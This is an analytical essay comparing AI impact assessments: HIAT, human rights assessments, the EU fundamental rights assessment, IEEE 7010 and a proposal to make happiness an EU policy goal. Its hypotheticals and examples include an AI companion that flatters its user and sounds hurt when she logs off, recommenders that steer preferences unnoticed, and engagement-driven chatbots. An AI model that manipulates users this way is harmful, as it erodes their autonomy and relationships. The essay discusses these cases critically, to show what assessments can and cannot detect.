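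In the first experiment, 125 people imagined a long drive. Wellbeing was 0.54 points higher when human and AI shared the work than when the human led, and 1.62 points higher than when the AI led. In the second, 269 people imagined buying a laptop, and average wellbeing was 5.82 with shared decisions, 5.56 with human-led ones and 5.06 when the AI locked in its own recommendation. The type of collaboration explained 12.5% of the variation in scores (η² = 0.125). The gap between shared and AI-led decisions was about 0.8 standard deviations.

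These differences are big, and random assignment makes them better evidence of cause than the Fitbit scores. But the participants only read a short description and reported how they thought they would feel, without driving a car or buying a laptop. Imagining something for a few minutes is a weak guide to whether it would give someone a lasting sense of purpose. The results support asking about autonomy when a company designs an assistant, but they don't show how using one for months would affect people.

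### Feeling free while being steered

Participants in the laptop experiment could see exactly what the AI was allowed to decide. In many real systems, this is harder to see. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) describes how AI can influence people without their noticing, through the order of options, the default settings and what it emphasises. Someone influenced this way may still give the highest possible score on an autonomy questionnaire. Calvo and colleagues accept this about YouTube, writing that a viewer unaware of the bias in the recommendations "is likely to feel highly autonomous".

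The conceptions of autonomy that Hofmann discusses include agency, the capacity to act on one's beliefs and values, and authenticity, which requires that a person's choices fit their true self and that they can reflect on why they want what they want. The viewer in the bigotry example largely keeps their agency, since they can search for something else or close the page. Their authenticity is in doubt, however, because the system has distorted their view of what other people think and their opinions have changed in response.

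The no-deception condition partly answers this. Under the 2020 definition, a high score is not enough if the system has misled the person who gave it. Calvo and colleagues also draw on the philosophical idea that people act autonomously when they would endorse their motives on reflection. They argue that a technology that hides relevant facts prevents people from doing so.

However, the condition covers "deception or deliberate misinformation", and much steering involves neither. Calvo and colleagues doubt that YouTube's developers intended to radicalise anyone. Every recommended video might be accurate, and the company might explain on a help page how it selects them. A viewer could read that page, approve of the system and still end up with preferences that it helped to form. Their later endorsement would be weak evidence, because it would come from those same preferences.

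A self-report scale cannot detect successful deception, because respondents don't know they have been deceived. An assessor also has to examine the system. Calvo and colleagues suggest starting with the algorithm's goal, which developers have to define mathematically, and asking what would happen if the system used any effective means to reach it. If the goal is to maximise viewing time, the assessor can check whether the system does so by narrowing what people see.

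The company could also explain to a random half of its users, in plain terms, how the system chose their last fifty recommendations, and then give everyone the autonomy questionnaire. If the informed users scored much lower, the others' high scores would depend partly on not knowing how the system worked. The experiment would still miss people whose values had already changed, so a better study would assign new users to different recommenders and compare their views some months later.

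A low autonomy score can also be misleading. A gambling app that makes users wait ten minutes before placing another bet would probably feel controlling, even to someone who wants to gamble less. Peters and colleagues call the basic needs "always safe targets for design" because nobody can feel too willing, too competent or too connected. That may be true of the needs, but targeting the scores is risky, because a company can raise its autonomy score either by putting less pressure on its users or by making the pressure harder to notice.

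### Why guidelines have changed so little

HIAT would combine measures like these with an ethical framework such as the European guidelines. However, Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024), who included Calvo and Cave, concluded in their review *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* that the more than 80 guidelines for responsible AI "currently fail to impact practice". They searched for published criticism, found 466 results, and kept the five problems that were clearly defined and appeared in at least ten sources. The guidelines are too abstract, their values conflict, it is hard to measure whether a company has fulfilled them, responsibility is spread across many teams, and few people inside companies push for them.

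Sadek and colleagues searched for limitations and problems, so their review shows what critics complain about but doesn't measure how often guidelines work. They do cite one direct test, in which reading a professional code of ethics had virtually no effect on how software engineers and students responded to eleven ethical scenarios.

Sadek and colleagues' discussion of measurement supports HIAT's second recommendation. Companies can count clicks and likes, but they lack indicators of how a system affects users' wellbeing, so they tend to judge their staff on speed and technical performance. An engineer who slows a project to protect users then looks worse at the job. Sadek and colleagues also describe how companies weaken principles that conflict with their business. Meta promises users transparency and control, but full control would let people avoid the topics that keep them scrolling,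 so the company instead offers a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?". In a HIAT report, Meta could describe that button under "human agency and oversight" and say nothing more, but this would be harder if it also had to publish how many users say they use the app more than they would like.

The review is therefore strongest as evidence against a HIAT that consists of headings and prose. The engineers and students in the test only read a code, and nobody measured the effects of their decisions or held them accountable for the results. Sadek and colleagues recommend that companies choose measures together with the people affected, then use them to judge managers' performance or a system's success. For the tutoring app, pupils and teachers might choose confidence in class as a measure, and the product manager's appraisal would depend partly on it. The manager would then have a reason to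 fix the exercises, but also to raise the score by surveying the most confident classes.

Sadek and colleagues see a similar weakness in algorithmic impact assessments, which they say can turn into hurried checklists because the organisation decides what to cover, who takes part and who sees the report. Calvo, Peters and Cave leave the same decisions open for HIAT. Sadek and colleagues recommend more participation and a stronger sense of responsibility among developers. They give several toolkits as examples, but acknowledge that hardly anyone has evaluated whether these work.

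## Human rights assessment and the rules that followed

A company that chooses its own measures can leave out the ones that would embarrass it. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) gives it less choice, because governments have already agreed on a list of rights in treaties, and courts have spent decades working out what those rights require.

### How a rights assessment reasons

The assessment starts from rights-holders, the people whose rights a system could affect. An advertiser has a stake in the tutoring app, but a pupil has a claim to privacy and education that the company should respect even when doing so costs money.

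For each right, the assessor asks how likely the system is to harm it and how severe the harm would be. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people suffer it and how hard it would be to remedy. The risk of wrongly evicting ten families can therefore take priority over the risk of a minor inconvenience to thousands of people.

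Most rights have limits. A government may read a suspect's messages, for example, but only if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. Benefits to other people help to show that the aim is worth pursuing, but they aren't enough to pass the test. If an agency could catch as much fraud with half the data, collecting all of it fails the test, no matter how many taxpayers approve. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, have no exceptions.

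Two years before the comment appeared, Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar in Turin, proposed applying this kind of reasoning to AI. His "Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment", set out in *AI and Big Data* (Mantelero, 2018), combined a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations with a committee of experts. HIAT's wide scope was therefore not new. Mantelero also rejected a separate assessment for AI, because the values at stake depend on where people use a system. Freedom of choice may matter most in healthcare, while equal treatment may matter most in a city's public services. Calvo and colleagues, by contrast, wanted one framework for every use of intelligent technology.

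Mantelero had earlier suggested making such an assessment compulsory, but businesses considered this too burdensome and complex, so the 2018 version is voluntary. Using human rights as the standard limits what a company can leave out, but it doesn't oblige the company to do an assessment.

Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, wrote a more recent version for the European Commission, meant for researchers who apply for EU funding, though it is not official EU guidance. Researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights, according to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. An average can hide a serious risk to one right. If an assessor scores the risk to four rights from 1 (low) to 4 (very high) and gets 1, 1, 1 and 4, the average is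 1.75, which rounds to medium. The Catalan data protection authority's free desktop tool also rates each affected right separately, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

### The link through the European guidelines

The comment's only link to human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is the framework it suggests, the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which are based on fundamental rights. The EU's expert group derived its four ethical principles from those rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Under "human agency and oversight", the group also called for a fundamental rights impact assessment wherever a system could harm people's rights. It said developers should do this before building the system, and ask whether they can reduce the risks or justify them as necessary in a democratic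 society.

A team that followed the guidelines closely would therefore carry out a rights assessment as part of its HIAT. Someone who read only the seven headings could easily miss this step, because none contains the word "rights".

### When rights and wellbeing disagree

Suppose an adult pays for an AI companion that flatters her and sounds hurt when she logs off. She agreed to the terms, the company stores her conversations securely, and she can cancel at any time. After six months she sees her friends less and tells a researcher that she opens the app because she would feel guilty if she didn't. She has lost some autonomy in the sense used in self-determination theory (SDT), and a questionnaire could detect the change.

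A rights assessor would have trouble identifying a breach of the user's rights. The user's privacy is intact, and freedom of thought protects her more clearly from coercion than from flattery. The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour, but only when they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The assessor might decide differently if the user were a child. Mantelero's 2026 note gives the example of companion robots in education, which may affect children's freedom of thought and their rights as children by suggesting values to them.

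Suppose a welfare agency uses software to decide claims from 100,000 people. The agency pays 99,000 of them two weeks sooner, and each rates their life 0.1 points higher on the ladder from 0 to 10. It wrongly cuts off the other 1,000, whose ratings each fall by 3 points. The gains total 9,900 points and the losses 3,000, so average wellbeing rises by about 0.07 points, and by that measure the software is a success.

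A rights assessor would consider the 1,000 people separately, asking whether most of them belong to one ethnic group or have the same disability, and whether they can get someone to correct the decision before the rent is due. Faster payments to everyone else would not resolve these concerns. The agency should be able to show that it took reasonable steps to avoid these errors and that people can challenge them. It doesn't have to be infallible, since caseworkers make mistakes too.

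HIAT could also catch this problem, which averaging hides, if assessors reported the scores of the worst-affected people separately. But Calvo and colleagues do not ask for this, and they set no limit on how much a few people may lose so that others can gain. Human rights provide such a limit, while wellbeing measures can detect harms that breach no clear right, such as the companion app's.

### What other AI assessments cover

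Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, compared the assessments available by August 2021. They searched academic databases and the web, contacted 242 organisations and found 181 documents. They excluded most of these because they gave no practical guidance or used AI for some other kind of assessment. The remaining 38 included the comment on HIAT. Academic institutions had produced 16 of the 38 and public bodies nine.

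Human rights were the most frequent topic, and Stahl and colleagues cite 21 documents for it. The comment is not among them, but it is one of the 17 they cite for ethics. They also cite the comment for drawing on psychology, and they list it among the assessments with explicit phases or steps, although it has none.

HIAT's lack of penalties was typical. Most of the assessments relied on describing their benefits to encourage use, with little reference to legal duties or to sanctions for skipping an assessment. Stahl and colleagues worry that companies could use them for "ethics washing", to look responsible and avoid regulation. They also expect the number of assessments to grow, which would make it harder to choose one. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, had already made a similar complaint about responsible AI tools in general, citing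 a review that identified 106 of them.

Stahl and colleagues analysed documents, so their review cannot show which assessments lead to better systems. They expected this to be difficult or impossible to measure. But they describe a 2017 study in which Berk measured the effects of an AI system that gave a parole board forecasts about prisoners. Berk asked whether the forecasts changed how many prisoners the board released, which ones it released and how many were arrested afterwards. The board had introduced the system gradually, so Berk could compare decisions made with and without it. An assessor could use the same approach for a HIAT if a company released a product to some users before others.

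### Later standards and rules

The IEEE's standard on wellbeing, IEEE 7010-2020, is the closest to HIAT in subject. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, describe its assessment in *IEEE 7010* as a cycle of five activities. First, an organisation analyses its system and interviews users and other people it might affect. For a school product, these should include pupils, teachers, parents and administrators. Second, it chooses indicators from twelve domains of wellbeing, including health, work, community and government, and explains each choice. Third, it collects data, starting with a baseline so that it can track changes. Fourth, it uses the results to improve the system, and fifth, it repeats the process.

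The standard supplies much of the procedure that HIAT lacks, and its indicators come from established research. But it is only a "recommended practice", which is less strict than a standard that sets out what an organisation must do. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues' case studies, on autonomous vehicles and healthcare robots, are hypothetical, so they illustrate the method without testing it.

The table also includes two more recent sets of guidance. HUDERIA is a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, adopted it in November 2024. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is guidance on AI impact assessment from two international standards bodies. The first column gives each assessment's status in December 2026.

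| Assessment and status | Who must assess | When | Which effects count | Who sees the result | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIAT: proposal from 2020 | Not specified, but makers take part | From early design, and again after release | Health, wellbeing, privacy, autonomy, democracy | Not specified | Not specified |
| IEEE 7010-2020: voluntary | Nobody; it is for organisations that design, buy or use AI | Throughout the system's life | Twelve domains of wellbeing | The organisation decides | The organisation improves the system |
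| Canada's AIA: in force | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | At the start of design, and again before production | Rights, health and wellbeing, economic interests, ecosystems | The public | The score determines which safeguards are compulsory |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment: applies from 2 December 2027 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance | Before first use, with updates | Fundamental rights | The market surveillance authority | The user of the system sets out its safeguards, but needs no approval |
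| HUDERIA: voluntary guidance | Nobody, unless a government requires it | Throughout the system's life | Human rights, democracy, the rule of law | Whoever adopts the method decides | A plan to reduce the harms |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025: voluntary guidance | Nobody; it is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Throughout the system's life | Effects on individuals, groups and society | The organisation decides | The results inform the organisation's risk management |

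Only Canada and the EU require an assessment, and both require it of organisations that use AI, as AI Now proposed. Canada's tool considers effects on wellbeing, but it covers only decisions made by federal departments. Neither set of rules would require the maker of the companion app to check whether its customers feel guilty about logging off.

### The EU's rights assessment

In 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI. According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to many of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The rights assessment applies only to Annex III systems, so it follows the earlier date, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental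 rights impact assessment*.

The organisation will have to fill in a standard template before it starts using the system, notify the authority of the results and update the information when circumstances change. The Commission published a draft template on 16 November 2026. It is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has asked organisations to try the template on their own systems. The duty has not begun, so there is no record yet of how well organisations comply.

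The Act's high-risk uses include software that evaluates pupils' learning and steers what they do next, so a state school would probably have to assess the tutoring app. The app's maker would not have to do this assessment, although the Act separately requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In similar cases, the school may rely on an assessment the maker has already done. A thorough HIAT could then save the school a lot of work, but the school would be relying on a report by the company that sold it the app.

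EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that the rights assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. But the amended law lets organisations refer to their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), and EDRi is concerned that this could narrow the rights assessment to data protection. HIAT, which would also include existing DPIAs, has the same weakness. For example, a DPIA of the companion app could thoroughly assess the security of users' conversations without examining why users keep having them.

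For the largest online platforms, another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is closer to HIAT. It requires them to assess risks to elections, fundamental rights and people's mental wellbeing, so it covers many of the effects that Calvo and colleagues discussed in connection with YouTube. Some companies have been reluctant to act on such risks. *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that Microsoft and Google refused to meet fact-checking obligations under a code of practice linked to the Act. These reports are about what companies do to reduce risks and don't show how well they assess them.

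### Influence and resemblance

Stahl and colleagues cite the comment as one of two academic proposals for applying impact assessment to AI. They also rely on it for two of the difficulties they discuss: AI's effects are hard to model, and AI systems keep changing after an assessment.

A law or standard's resemblance to HIAT is weaker evidence that the comment influenced it, because many of the shared ideas are older than the comment. The European guidelines called for a fundamental rights impact assessment in April 2019, ten months before the comment appeared. Calvo and colleagues mention Canada's tool in the comment. Members of the group that wrote IEEE 7010 had already contributed to an IEEE chapter on AI and wellbeing published in March 2019.

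The proposal by Wachter and colleagues, published in October 2026, resembles HIAT more closely than any of these laws does. They argue that EU technology policy has two goals, to protect rights and values and to promote innovation and competition, and that it should add happiness as a third. Their main reason is that making a technology less harmful doesn't make it beneficial. They also argue that the public deserves something in return for subsidising AI companies through tax breaks, public funding, access to land and data, and lenient regulation.

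A company that wanted such support would have to predict measurable benefits for people's happiness, justify its design choices and supply scientific evidence. Regulators would later hold it to its predictions. Wachter and colleagues base their account of happiness on the three needs in SDT, and apply them to cases like the companion app. They argue that chatbots designed to keep people engaged leave less opportunity for human connection, and that flattering, personalised answers can reduce autonomy. Both HIAT and this proposal draw on existing psychological research, which could explain the resemblance even if HIAT had no influence on the proposal.

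Unlike HIAT, Wachter and colleagues' proposal gives governments a way to put pressure on companies, because governments could refuse to support a company that promised no benefit. This would work for grants and tax breaks. It would be harder with lenient copyright enforcement, which they also count as a subsidy, because companies don't apply for it. They suggest that regulators and judges could also order design changes or impose bigger penalties when a product harms people's happiness.

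Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave many questions about measurement and enforcement for later work. Much of their evidence concerns people's lives in general, such as a study of 123 countries in which people with more autonomy were more satisfied with life. This evidence does little to help a regulator estimate how much a particular chatbot could raise anyone's happiness. Someone would still have to decide how large a benefit a company must promise and who runs the survey.
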